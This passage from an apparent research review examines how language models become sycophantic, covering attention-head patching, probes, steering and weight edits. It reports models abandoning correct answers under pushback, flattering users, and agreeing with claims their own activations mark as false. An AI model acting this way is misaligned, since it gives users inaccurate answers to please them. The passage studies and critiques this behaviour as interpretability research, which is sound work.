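They ranked the heads for this last test by the model's scores on the same two accuracy measures when each head was ablated alone, so the result may be somewhat inflated. Plain accuracy is also a narrow measure of harm, because the model already answered every plain question correctly without help.

The signal is less concentrated in the other two models.

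| Model | Answer retrieval begins | Sycophantic answers left after patching | Best gain from ablating one head | Largest loss in plain accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Layer 17 of 32 | 13.5% (4 heads) | 44% | 6% |
| Mistral-7B | Layer 18 of 32 | 18.6% (10 heads) | 16.0% | 4.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Layer 28 of 42 | 23.0% (10 heads), 13.1% (20 heads) | 17.8% | 5.3% |

The idea that a few heads carry the opinion therefore fits Llama best. All three models have 7 to 9 billion parameters, and Chen and colleagues tested only factual questions with a single opinion. Larger models are harder to study this way because patching heads one at a time takes a lot of compute. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026), which looks for heads involved in both sycophancy and lying, reports such patching only for models of up to 8 billion parameters.

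### How a late head picks an option

Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) studied the later step in more detail in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*. In their prompts, the user offers to "make the case for the answer I believe" and gives a short logical, credibility-based or emotional argument for a wrong option. A system prompt tells the model to put accuracy before agreement, but Llama-3-8B still switched to the user's answer in 42.5% of cases where it had first answered correctly.

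One head in layer 17 accounted for much of the switch. Restoring its output from a run without the argument raised the probability of the correct answer by 47.3 percentage points. Restoring only its attention pattern, and not the content it copied, raised it by 42.1 points. The head thus seems to copy whichever option it attends to, and the argument seems to work mainly by redirecting its attention. Gemma-3-12B, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen3-4B each have one or two heads that behave similarly.

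What decides which option gets the attention? Sun, Kong and colleagues approximated the attention score of option j as

score(j) ≈ c (u_q · r_T)(u_k · r_j),

where r_T is the vector at the last token, r_j is the vector at the end of option j, u_q and u_k are two learned directions, and c is a positive constant. The factor with r_T is the same for every option, so the option with the largest value of u_k · r_j wins. When they raised that value for an option of their choosing, Llama picked that option 55.7% of the time and the other models did so 76% to 90% of the time, compared with 25% for an intervention that had no effect on the choice. These figures come from a change of eight standard deviations, far outside the normal range, so they show that the direction can control the choice more than how strongly it does so in ordinary runs.

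Earlier heads attend to the argument and change the options' vectors. For each model, Sun, Kong and colleagues picked eight of these heads and copied their outputs from the persuasive run into a control run, in which a phrase like "a person" replaced the name of the wrong answer. This produced 72% of the drop in the correct answer's probability in Llama, but only 12% in Gemma.

Sun, Kong and colleagues found the user's influence in the vectors at the options, whereas Chen and colleagues found it in the vector at the last token. The order of the text probably explains much of this difference. A model processes text from left to right, so an option's vector can only contain information from earlier text. Sun, Kong and colleagues put the argument before the options, where it can change how the model processes each one. When the user objects in a second turn, the objection comes after the options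 and can only affect the answer through later tokens. An attention score depends on both the query and the key, so a user's opinion can redirect the same head by changing either one.

These late heads also help the model answer questions that don't involve persuasion. Sun, Kong and colleagues also used questions for which the right answer is "cannot be determined" until the text includes one more sentence of evidence. They took the output of Llama's layer 17 head from the run with the evidence and inserted it into the run without the evidence. This alone changed the answer to the supported option in 44.6% of 500 pairs. The same intervention worked in 47.4% of pairs in Gemma, but in at most 6% for either of the two heads in Qwen. Switching off a head like this would interfere with answering in general, which is a good reason to look for the opinion earlier in the computation.

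### Do the opinion heads just copy a token?

A simpler explanation is that the opinion heads are induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that came after it. In the prompts that Chen and colleagues used, the user writes "I believe the answer is (B)", and the researchers started the assistant's reply with "I believe the answer is (". A head that finds the earlier bracket and copies the next token would output B without representing an opinion.

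Chen and colleagues therefore changed the format in three ways and checked whether the same early heads mattered each time.

| Format | Correlation with the original effects | Top ten heads shared |
|---|---|---|
| Free-form answers, with no letters | 0.85 | 8 |
| Opinion given in a second turn | 0.73 | 8 |
| Opinion describes the answer without naming it | 0.86 | 8 |

The free-form questions come from TriviaQA and have no answer options. The user suggests a wrong answer that the model had ranked as a plausible alternative. This test shows that the heads don't depend on the letters A to D, but a head could still copy the first word of the suggested answer. In the second-turn test, the model first answers correctly, and the user then objects and proposes another letter, which a head could also copy.

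The most convincing test uses descriptions of the answer. Instead of naming hydrogen, the user says they believe the answer is "the lightest and most abundant element, forming the bulk of stars". Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the descriptions, and a program checked that none of them shared a content word with the answer or mentioned its letter. The user's statement therefore contains no answer token to copy, yet eight of the ten strongest heads were the same. Some part of the model must identify which option fits the description, and the heads carry the result.

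Chen and colleagues also tested directly whether the opinion heads behave like induction heads. They gave Llama sequences of 50 random tokens, repeated once. At each token in the second copy, they measured how strongly each head attended to the token that came next in the first copy, and how much the head's output raised that token's score. Seven of Llama's 1,024 heads were in the top 5% on both measures, and none of the seven was among the ten opinion heads. In Mistral and Gemma, five and three of the twenty opinion heads attended to the correct token unusually often, but none scored high on the second measure.

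Evidence from persuasion supports the same conclusion about the later heads. Sun, Kong and colleagues replaced the name of the wrong answer in each argument with an indirect description, such as "the Father of History" for Herodotus. Wrong answers fell from 46.7% to 33.6% in Llama and from 53.9% to 26.7% in Qwen, so the name explains part of the arguments' effect. However, the heads that had mattered most with the name present still mattered most without it.

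If the heads don't copy a word, they might carry either the answer itself or a reference to it, like the pointers in the lookback account. To find out, Chen and colleagues moved a head's output from one trivia question to an unrelated one. An answer should keep its meaning in the new prompt, while a reference would have nothing to refer to. Moving the output of opinion heads raised the probability of the first question's wrong answer about a fifth as much as moving the output of answer retrieval heads did. The researchers conclude that opinion heads carry mainly a reference.

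That conclusion is plausible but uncertain. Answer retrieval heads write in a form the model can output almost directly, so they would probably have the larger effect even if both kinds of head carried answers. A test like the one with two drinks would be more decisive. If an opinion head's output refers to the second option, inserting it into a new multiple-choice question should make the model favour the second option, whatever that option's content.

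### An opinion without an owner

An attributed belief includes what someone believes and who believes it, but the tests above examine only the belief's content. The opinion belongs to the user in every format, so a head that carried only "someone has put forward B" would pass every test.

A comparison by Chen and colleagues suggests that text asserting an answer may engage many of the same heads even when it doesn't attribute the answer to anyone. They repeated their analysis on the Llama-3.1-8B base model, which has no user or assistant, and replaced the opinion with the sentence "The answer is (B)." They gave the post-trained model the same wording in its chat format. Seven of the ten strongest early heads were the same in both models.

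Post-training increased the early heads' share of the opinion's effect. The ten strongest early heads in the post-trained model each restored 0.116 of the preference on average, compared with 0.051 for the same heads in the base model. The averages for the ten strongest late heads were almost identical, at 0.118 and 0.117. Because the measure is a share of the total shift, the increase in the early heads doesn't show that the opinion moves the model further overall.

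To test whether these heads represent who holds an opinion, a researcher would keep the claim fixed and change who makes it. Models agree more with "I believe" than with "they believe", so some component must respond to the difference, though not necessarily these heads. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) uses prompts that would suit this test. Each has a line identifying the speaker as either the user or a verified expert source, followed by a claim in identical words.

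A second test, which Chen and colleagues also did not run, would ablate the opinion heads and ask the model, "What do I think the answer is?" If the model can still report the belief, the heads are better described as a route by which a claim reaches the factual answer. That result would be unsurprising under the slot-and-router account.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that agreement with users mostly reflects a model's general tendency to revise its answers when the prompt contains new information. They told four closed models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5, either that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would. The user's wrong claim shifted the answers by a similar amount in both cases. So, at least on factual questions, the models didn't seem to agree in order to please a user who would see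 the answer.

They also looked for shared machinery in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Setting a single weight w to zero changes the model's loss ℓ on a given reply by about

−w · ∂ℓ/∂w.

A large positive value means that removing the weight should make the reply less likely. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad averaged this value over 512 cases in which the model had given in to a user. From the model's billions of weights, they excluded those that also mattered for neutral questions, then set the 1,000 highest-scoring of the rest to zero.

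Sycophancy fell, including on new questions and with new wording, and general abilities stayed about the same. But the models also became less likely to accept corrections from experts, reference works and tools when their own first answer was wrong. When the researchers repeated the selection using only cases where the model had followed a reliable source, about a third of the weights were the same. Repeating the original selection with different random examples gave an overlap of 70% to 85%, so sycophancy and following reliable sources depend on some of the same weights, but not all.

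Chen and colleagues' ablation could not have detected this drawback, because a model that ignored everything it was told would keep its plain accuracy and never agree sycophantically. Before treating the opinion heads as a safe target, a researcher would have to check that the model can still accept a user's correction when the user is right.

The trade-off also appears without any intervention. In a test where half of the suggestions were correct, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggested answer 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. When a credible source made the suggestion, the figures were 27% and 98%.

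### Pushback works through other heads

When a user only asks "Are you sure?", the user proposes no answer for the opinion heads to carry. Chen and colleagues compared two second-turn messages that both begin "I don't think that's right." One continues with "I believe the answer is (B)", and the other with "Are you sure?" They replaced each head's output just before the second answer with its output just before the first.

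The early heads' effects under pushback correlated only weakly (0.27) with their effects under a stated opinion, and only four of the top ten heads were the same in both cases. Replacing some heads' outputs helped to restore the correct answer after pushback but made the wrong answer more likely after a stated opinion. This fits what Huang and Zhang found in closed models, where yielding to an opinion was almost unrelated to yielding to pushback.

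After the user had expressed doubt, probes could read the model's original, correct answer from several of the pushback heads. Chen and colleagues infer that these heads suppress that answer, which lets another one take its place. This is a reasonable reading, but the patching measure is the difference between the scores of two letters, so it rises whether a patch stops a head from suppressing the old answer or from promoting the new one. The probe results don't establish suppression either, because a head that contained the correct answer could be supporting it. Measuring what each head adds to the score of the original letter alone would be a more direct test.

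The result also comes from fewer models. Mistral showed a similar separation, although pushback changed only 10.7% of its answers. Pushback changed Gemma's answer on only 0.8% of questions, and the resulting 12 examples were too few to analyse.

### Heads that attend to doubt

In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) studied pushback by first training probes and then steering. They asked Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B questions from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions, and let the models answer in their own words. The user then replied, "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" Gemma abandoned 40.7% of its correct answers and Llama 51.7%.

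Probes trained to tell these reversals from cases where the model stood firm reached 99.6% accuracy on Gemma's residual stream and 97.3% on the output of the small neural networks between its attention steps. Only a few attention heads, in the middle layers, gave high accuracy. The wording of the replies may partly explain these scores. In the examples that Genadi and colleagues print, the model starts by apologising when it gives in but not when it stands firm, so a probe that read activations from the reply could do well by recognising an apology.

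Steering is therefore the more useful evidence. The table shows how often the models abandoned a correct answer.

| Intervention | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| System prompt asking for truthfulness | 40.7% | 37.5% |
| Random direction, attention heads | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| Probe direction, attention heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| Probe direction, small neural networks | 43.9% | 44.4% |
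| Probe direction, residual stream | 41.2% | 44.2% |

Only intervening on the attention heads clearly improved both models, even though the probes on the residual stream were nearly perfect. In Llama, a random direction also lowered the rate by nine points, so perhaps a third of the improvement there comes from disturbing the heads in any direction. The effect carried over only weakly to other questions. On MMLU, the rate fell from 52.0% to 44.4% in Gemma and from 63.9% to 58.8% in Llama, where the system prompt did slightly better.

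Steering did more than make the models keep their first answers. It raised Gemma's accuracy after the challenge by 11 points, and the published rates imply that more than half of this gain came from correcting answers that were wrong at first.

Genadi and colleagues then compared what the heads attended to while Gemma wrote its second answer. The 32 heads with the most accurate probes attended mostly to the user's expression of doubt and the model's own apology, while the 32 with the least accurate probes spread their attention over the whole dialogue. The researchers treat this as a correlation, since attention to a phrase doesn't prove that the phrase causes the reversal. In one of their examples, the steered model is asked whether Tyrannosaurus lived closer in time to Stegosaurus or to humans. It still apologises for its correct first answer but then repeats it, which suggests that an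 apology needn't lead to a reversal.

These may or may not be the same heads that Chen and colleagues found under pushback. The two teams used different models, and one chose heads by probe accuracy while the other chose them by their effect on the answer.

Genadi and colleagues also steered Gemma along a truth direction from earlier work. This made its answers more accurate both before and after the challenge, but it abandoned correct answers about as often as it did without steering. The truth direction and the direction for giving in were slightly opposed in the heads, with an average cosine similarity of −0.22, and they shared about a third of their 32 strongest heads.

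## Whether the model still represents the truth while it agrees

A model that knows the answer is helium may still agree with a user who says hydrogen, and there are two accounts of what happens to its knowledge when it does. The override account is that the model works out that helium is right, or at least that hydrogen is wrong, and a later step makes it agree anyway. The prevention account is that the user's opinion leads the model to hydrogen before it has retrieved helium.

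The accounts predict different probe results. If the model overrides the truth, a probe for the correct answer should detect "helium" in the middle layers even when the reply will be "hydrogen", and a truth probe trained on ordinary statements should classify the reply as false. If the opinion keeps the model from retrieving the correct answer, "helium" should be hard to detect at the position where the model picks its answer, and a truth probe may not distinguish the wrong reply from a right one.

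Most of the patching evidence on stated opinions favours prevention. Chen and colleagues found that the opinion reaches the last position before any answer is visible there, and the layer-by-layer decision score showed no strong early lead for the correct answer. But these methods mostly examine one position, and the model could represent the truth elsewhere, such as at the tokens of the correct option.

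### Two kinds of agreement

In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) compared models' agreement with false claims to their agreement with true ones. They used simple sums and facts that the models reliably got right when the user gave no opinion.

| User's claim about 18 − 12 | Model's reply | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | Sycophantic agreement |
| 6 | 6 | Genuine agreement |
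| 5 | 6 | Correct disagreement |
| 6 | 5 | Incorrect disagreement |

A model's reply matches the user's claim whether the model agrees with a true claim or a false one, so a probe can't distinguish the two cases using only the user's belief and the model's reply. A probe that distinguishes them across many sums must also use information about which claims are true.

For each behaviour, the researchers computed a direction as a difference of means:

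w = (mean of h with the behaviour) − (mean of h without it),

where h is the residual stream at the end of the reply. The score of a new example is h · w. They measured separation by AUROC, the probability that a random example with the behaviour scores higher than a random example without it. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1.

In layers 5 to 15 of Qwen3-30B, AUROC for the two kinds of agreement was about 0.6 to 0.8. A classifier on the early layers almost always recognised disagreement but confused the two kinds of agreement nearly half the time. In layers 20 to 30, AUROC exceeded 0.97. The cosine similarity between the directions for the two kinds of agreement fell from 0.99 in the earliest layers to about 0.6 at layer 20 and 0.07 at layer 25, then partly rose again. Excessive praise, such as calling a maths professor brilliant for asking about 18 − 12, was easy to separate by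 layer 8, and its direction stayed nearly perpendicular to the other two.

Vennemeyer and colleagues conclude that models represent sycophantic and genuine agreement separately. But one shared agreement signal combined with a truth signal could produce the same geometry. Suppose the activations contain a component a whenever the reply agrees with the user, and a perpendicular component t whenever the reply is true. With equal numbers of the four cases, the direction for genuine agreement is proportional to a + t and the direction for sycophantic agreement to a − t. Their cosine similarity is

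(|a|² − |t|²) / (|a|² + |t|²),

which is near 1 while the truth signal is weak and 0 when the two signals are equally strong. The fall from 0.99 to 0.07 may therefore show only that the model has worked out whether the sum is right.

The researchers also wrote the model's replies, because the unsteered model almost never agreed with a false claim on these questions. They inserted "I think 18-12=5" as its reply and recorded the activations afterwards. The result shows that the model can register a false sum after it appears in its own turn, but not that a model has this information while it is deciding to agree, so both accounts can explain the result. The same limit applies to Tran's finding that Qwen2.5-7B rated answers it had adopted from the user as probably false.

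### How selective the steering is

Vennemeyer and colleagues then added each direction to the activations and divided the change in the intended behaviour by the largest change in any of the others. In Qwen3-30B, this ratio averaged 23 across layers for sycophantic agreement and 17 for genuine agreement. In Llama-3.1-8B, the averages were 7 and 8.

The starting rates make these ratios hard to interpret. Before steering, the model agreed with every true claim and almost no false ones. The researchers steered sycophantic agreement upwards, when genuine agreement could not rise any further, and genuine agreement downwards, when sycophantic agreement had almost no room to fall. A direction that only made the model agree more or less often would have passed both tests. Removing the other behaviours' directions from each vector did not stop the steering from working. That makes this explanation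 less likely, but the same limits on the rates still applied.

A test on questions about common misconceptions avoids most of this problem. Before steering, Qwen3-30B agreed sycophantically with 49.8% of prompts and genuinely with about 6%. Steering against sycophantic agreement lowered the first rate by 4.5 percentage points and the second by 0.2, which are relative drops of about 9% and 3%. The direction is therefore somewhat selective, but much less so than a reader would infer from the published ratio of 26, and the effect is small.

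### Heads that register a false claim

Manav Pandey argues for the override account in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*. In these prompts, the user states a right or wrong answer to a trivia question and asks, "Am I correct?" For each attention head, Pandey measured how far the average output at the last token differed between right and wrong claims:

importance = ‖W(v_wrong − v_right)‖,

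where v is the head's average output in each case and W is the matrix that writes it to the residual stream. Pandey then ranked the heads again using bare statements that the model had to judge true or false.

In twelve open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, 40% to 87% of the top attention heads appeared in both rankings, compared with about one head expected by chance. In Gemma-2-2B, 13 of the top 15 heads appeared in both. Setting these shared heads to zero raised the model's agreement with wrong claims from 28% to 81% but barely changed its accuracy on the true-or-false questions, which went from 69% to 70%. Pandey concludes that the heads carry a signal that the claim is wrong, and that the model agrees despite this signal.

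Chen and colleagues object that these heads probably reflect truthfulness, not the user's opinion. The user states an opinion in both versions of Pandey's prompt, so comparing them cancels out any signal that reflects only the presence of an opinion. The comparison then mainly measures the difference between true and false claims, as does the second ranking. A large overlap between the rankings is therefore unsurprising and gives little reason to call the heads a sycophancy circuit.

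The objection weakens the override account less, because that account requires only that a truth signal be present when the model agrees. A bigger problem is that the rankings average over all prompts, whether or not the model agreed. Llama-3.3-70B agreed with only 3.5% of wrong claims, so its signal comes almost entirely from cases where it did not agree.

Qwen3-8B provides better evidence because it agreed with every wrong claim in one test set. A probe trained on its activations for right and wrong claims also separated true from false statements, with an AUROC of 0.85. This suggests that the model's activations encoded that the claims were wrong before it agreed with them.

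The heads' causal role is less consistent. Setting them to zero raised agreement in Gemma-2-2B but lowered it by 61 percentage points in Qwen3-8B. In Llama-3.1-70B, Pandey could not distinguish the effect of replacing their outputs with averages from that of replacing random heads, but removing the whole sycophancy direction raised agreement by 10.5 points.

Pandey also used the logit lens to look for a correct answer that the model later overrides. The gap in answer scores between runs where the model resisted and runs where it agreed peaked before the final layer in Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B, but not in Llama-3.1-70B. A shrinking gap between the two groups isn't enough to show an override, because the runs that end in agreement would themselves have to favour the correct answer first and then switch.

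Pandey trained Mistral-7B to disagree with wrong users, which cut its agreement from 28% to 2%. A probe fitted on users' claims scored almost the same on plain statements before this training (0.844) and after it (0.836). The training therefore seems to have changed how the model responds to false claims more than whether it can recognise them.

### Truth probes on sycophantic answers

If a model represents its reply as false, a general truth probe might detect this. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested this with replies that the models wrote themselves. The researchers first recorded a model's answer to a science or maths question, then added a biography of an expert user who preferred another answer and collected cases where the model switched. The control cases had the same biography and question, but the user preferred a different answer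 and the model kept its original one.

Probes trained on one type of statement (definitions, empirical facts, logic or fiction) worked well on the other types. They scored only 0.62 on sycophantic answers in Llama-3.3-70B and 0.59 in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.74 in the corresponding base models. Ying and colleagues suggest that post-training makes the representation of sycophantic answers less like that of other falsehoods.

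The low scores count against a simple version of the override account, in which the model represents its sycophantic answer as false in the same way as other falsehoods. They don't show that the truth is absent, since truth directions can invert over a conversation. The models may also have been less sure of these answers than of simple sums. If a mathematician's opinion changed what the model represented as true, a truth probe should not classify the new answer as false.

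A single probe trained on all the types of truth plus the sycophantic answers performed well on all of them. Ying and colleagues take this as evidence that a general truth direction exists alongside more specific ones, which is the "spectrum" in their title. They acknowledge that the general direction might just be a sum of specific ones. A probe could score well by adding a truth direction to a separate direction for changed answers, even if the model had no common signal. Steering Llama-3.1-8B along the general direction slightly reduced its preference for correct answers, while steering along most of the specific directions slightly increased it.

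Their results are also a warning about comparing directions by cosine similarity. Most dimensions of the activations barely vary, so differences between two probes along those dimensions have little effect on their scores. Ying and colleagues weighted the comparison by the covariance Σ of the test data,

aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb),

where a and b are the two probe directions. This measure explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. Two directions can therefore look nearly perpendicular and still classify the same examples in similar ways.

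### Why the probe results conflict

Pandey attributes the conflict with Ying and colleagues' results to a difference in method. On this view, a probe trained on the full residual stream learns features specific to one task, while a difference of means isolates what the tasks share. But Pandey's appendix describes the probes that transferred well as ordinary logistic regressions on the residual stream, which doesn't fit this explanation.

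The choice of models may matter more. Pandey's probes scored 0.83 to 0.85 in Gemma-2-2B, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B, but only 0.61 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Qwen2.5-1.5B is the only one of the four from a family that Ying and colleagues also tested, and its score is close to theirs. It is also the smallest of the four, so its size could explain the low score.

The tasks differ too. Pandey's probe uses activations from the end of the user's message and tests whether the user's claim is true. Ying and colleagues use activations from the model's reply, after it has agreed. A model might register the user's claim as false without representing its own reply as a falsehood.

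The form of the question could also explain why Pandey favours a different account from Chen and colleagues. To answer "Am I correct?", the model must check a claim against its stored knowledge. To answer a multiple-choice question, it has to find an answer, and an opinion can influence that search before it finishes. Override might therefore be more common when models check claims, and prevention when they choose answers. Asking one model about the same facts in both forms would test this.

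When a user pushes back, a model can seem to preserve the truth better than it does. Chen and colleagues decoded the correct answer from the pushback heads, but the model had just written that answer in the conversation, so decoding it doesn't show that the model still represents it as true.

The private-grader test by Shapira and colleagues counts against one version of the override account, in which the model represents the truth but gives a different answer to please the user. They separately checked that the models could identify who would see the answer and use this information when it mattered. An override that doesn't depend on the audience remains possible.

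### One mechanism or several

When a user states an opinion on a question with no correct answer, the model has no truth to override. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) tests whether yielding on such opinions and yielding on facts share a representation. In the test conversations, the assistant first corrects a false claim or takes a neutral position on an opinion. The user then pushes back, and the model either gives in or holds its position. The table shows AUROC for probes that separate these two outcomes.

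| Model | Probe trained on | Tested on facts | Tested on opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | Facts | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Opinions | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Both | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Facts | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Opinions | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Both | 0.92 | 0.92 |

In Gemma, the probes for yielding on facts and yielding on opinions each worked nearly as well on the other kind, and the two steering vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.84. In Llama, transfer was much weaker and the similarity was −0.11. The steering results showed the same pattern. Gemma's two vectors were about equally effective on both kinds of yielding, while in Llama the vector built from facts changed yielding on opinions by 19 percentage points, compared with 59 for the vector built from opinions.

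Gemma's shared direction can't depend only on truth, because it also works for opinions. It may represent giving in, or just the wording of a concession, since the activations come from the end of the reply. Pandey, however, reported nearly perpendicular directions for facts and opinions in every model tested, including a smaller Gemma. The way each study defined its directions probably explains much of this difference. Pandey's factual direction contrasts true and false claims, while Baez and colleagues contrast giving in with not giving in.

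In Llama, the probe trained on both facts and opinions did well on both, even though probes trained on only one transferred poorly to the other. Ying and colleagues found the same pattern for truth. Steering also worked better with a separate vector for each. Without spoiling too many replies, Baez and colleagues could reduce yielding to 11% for facts and 14% for opinions with one combined vector, and to 9% and 7% with separate vectors.

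Noël, in *Belief Without Justification*, reports a much simpler mechanism. In ten of eleven post-trained models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, sycophancy depended on one weight matrix in one of the small neural networks between attention steps. Any such matrix can be written as

W = Σ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ,

where each term reads the input along one direction, vᵢ, and writes along another, uᵢ, with strength σᵢ. Shrinking the strongest part of the matrix lowered sycophancy by 31 to 77 percentage points. Strengthening it produced sycophancy on otherwise neutral prompts, with an increase of 18 points.

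Noël describes the result as a conflict between truthfulness and compliance within the same weights. The edit shows that a model can recover correct answers without retraining, but both accounts predict this, since the edit could either stop a late override or weaken the opinion's influence before the model retrieves an answer. Attention heads could also play a role even if a single matrix is important, because they could bring the opinion to the position where the matrix acts on it.

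The exception was Mistral-7B-v0.3, where compliance was spread across the matrix's components and the edit failed. Chen and colleagues also found the opinion signal more spread out in this model than in Llama, although they studied attention heads.

Even if a single mechanism produces factual sycophancy, it may not produce other kinds. When Shapira and colleagues removed the weights that supported factual sycophancy, they found no consistent drop in excessive praise for users' work or validation of users' moral views.

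### Agreement that builds up during reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering, so they can reach the correct answer and then talk themselves out of it. Duszenko (2026), in *Sycophantic Anchors*, looked for the sentences where this happens in four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. At each sentence, Duszenko had the model finish its reasoning 20 times from just before the sentence and 20 times from just after it. The sentence's importance is

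accuracy without the sentence − accuracy with it.

A sentence is a sycophantic anchor if it lowers the chance of a correct answer by at least 50 percentage points.

In one example, the user mentions that a tsunami destroyed their grandmother's village, then suggests tidal waves and sedimentation as the answer to a question about plate boundaries. The model initially favours the correct answer, earthquakes and volcanoes. In its fifth sentence, it cites the tsunami as a reason to choose the user's answer. The log ratio of the correct answer's probability to that of the user's answer falls from 5.4 to −2.4.

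Duszenko trained probes to recognise upcoming anchors from the last token of the prompt, and anchors from the anchor itself. The last two columns below compare activations with word counts, using a looser importance threshold of 0.2. Chance is 50% throughout.

| Model | End of prompt | At the anchor | Probe, looser threshold | Word counts, looser threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 55.1% | 72.9% | 91.9% | 76.7% |
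| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.2% | 74.1% | 74.0% | 74.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 68.3% | 76.8% | 75.2% | 72.3% |
| Falcon-H1R-7B | 66.7% | 78.4% | 67.2% | 75.9% |

Probe accuracy rose during the reasoning in every model, so the prompt doesn't fully determine whether the model will agree. But Duszenko goes too far in ruling out a bias before the reasoning starts, since three of the four probes were well above chance at the end of the prompt. The anchors also tend to come early, most often 5% to 15% of the way through the reasoning.

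In Falcon, word counts beat the probe by almost nine points, so the probe gives no evidence of a sycophancy signal beyond the text. Falcon combines attention with a state-space model, a second kind of memory, and Duszenko suggests that the signal is stored there. That is possible, but the information would still have to enter the residual stream before it could affect the answer. The probe also reads only the last token of each sentence, whereas the word counts cover the whole sentence. Duszenko's results for Falcon are also inconsistent: one analysis finds no signal at layer 34, and another reports 79% accuracy there.

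Duszenko proposes that sycophancy leaves a trace because the model has to suppress its knowledge of the correct answer. In the tsunami example, the model favours the correct answer first, which fits override better than prevention. But once the model writes a reason for the wrong answer, that text becomes part of its context and may change what the model represents as true. Applying a probe for the correct answer after the anchor could test whether the model still represents earthquakes and volcanoes as correct while it argues for tidal waves.

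## Agreement driven by what the model assumes about the user

In most of the experiments so far, the user states a claim and the model adopts it. People also ask chat assistants questions like "Was I wrong to skip my sister's party?", which contain no answer to copy. A model that replies "You did nothing wrong" may be responding to an inferred desire, such as a wish for reassurance.

Researchers call this social sycophancy, which *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) describes as excessive preservation of a user's positive self-image. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* that "sycophancy" alone can mean agreeing with a false claim, praising too much or withholding criticism. The ELEPHANT benchmark measures several social forms, including validation (affirming the user's feelings or perspective), indirectness (hedging instead of giving clear advice)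 and framing (accepting a questionable premise).

### Asking a model what it assumes

In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) propose that models are socially sycophantic because they misjudge what users want. They use "assumption" as shorthand and don't claim that models hold beliefs about users in a human sense.

In their free-form method, they prompt the model to "infer your top three possible mental models" of the user, give each a probability, and then write its reply. They ran it on personal advice questions, trivia, cancer questions with false premises, and ordinary chats. On the advice questions, "seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase, appearing in 12% to 16% of responses. The word "validation" appeared in about 26% of the assumptions about people asking for advice, but only 2% of those about ordinary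 chat users.

The structured method requires a score from 0 to 1 and a short explanation for each of nine dimensions. The first five in the table come from a psychological taxonomy of support, and Cheng and colleagues added the other four.

| Assumption about the user | Expected effect on social sycophancy |
|---|---|
| Seeks emotional support | Increase |
| Seeks companionship | Increase |
| Seeks to belong to a group | Increase |
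| Seeks information and guidance | Decrease |
| Seeks practical help | Decrease |
| Seeks validation | Increase |
| Is right | Increase |
| Knows more about the situation than the model | Increase |
| Seeks objectivity | Decrease |

Three people scored 90 of the prompts on the same dimensions. The three strongest models matched their judgements moderately well, with an average AUROC of about 0.72.

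### One post, two assumptions

One of the advice questions comes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The writer told a coworker that it's unhealthy to be fat and added in the post, "I realize I shouldn't have given advice that wasn't asked for". Llama-3.3-70B gave this user a score of 0.6 for seeking validation and 0.2 for being right.

In the post, the writer states the belief that giving the advice was a mistake. Neither score measures a belief that the model attributes to the writer. The validation score concerns what the writer wants, and the rightness score is the model's own assessment of what the writer did.

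A model that assumed only that the writer wants validation might reply that everyone misspeaks and that feeling guilty shows they care. This reply would score high on validation, but it could still treat the remark as a mistake. A model that assumed only that the writer is right might offer no comfort and explain how to raise a coworker's weight more tactfully. That reply would score high on framing because it accepts the premise that someone needed to raise it. Llama's actual scores predict a kind reply that doesn't excuse the remark.

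The results across many prompts fit this distinction. Replies were more validating when the model assumed the user wanted emotional support (average rank correlation 0.62), and they accepted the user's framing more when the model assumed the user was right (0.47).

### Probes and steering

Cheng and colleagues then trained linear probes to predict these scores from the activations of Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each probe's input is the average activation over all tokens in the user's prompt. They trained a separate probe for each dimension and each source of scores. Both models had probes for the scores from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama-3.3-70B, and Llama-3.1-8B also had probes for its own scores. Across the nine dimensions, this gave 9 × (3 + 4) = 63 probes.

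With scores from Llama-3.3-70B, the probes reached an average AUROC of 0.85 on that model and 0.81 on the smaller one. In the larger model, emotional support was the easiest assumption to decode (0.94) and belonging the hardest (0.71). The test was fairly easy because the probes only had to separate scores above 0.7 from scores below 0.3. Cheng and colleagues computed AUROC within each dataset, so a probe couldn't do well just by distinguishing advice questions from trivia. A probe could still rely on emotional wording, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the directions may reflect linguistic features that correlate with an assumption.

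To steer the model, the researchers added each probe's direction, multiplied by a strength α between −4 and 4, to the model's activations while it wrote its reply. A model then rated the replies from 1 to 5 for each kind of social sycophancy. For each assumption, the table shows for how many of the seven probes the rating reliably rose or fell as α increased.

| Assumption strengthened | Validation | Acceptance of the user's framing |
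|---|---|---|
| Seeks emotional support | Rose for 7 | No consistent change |
| Seeks validation | Rose for at least 6 | No consistent change |
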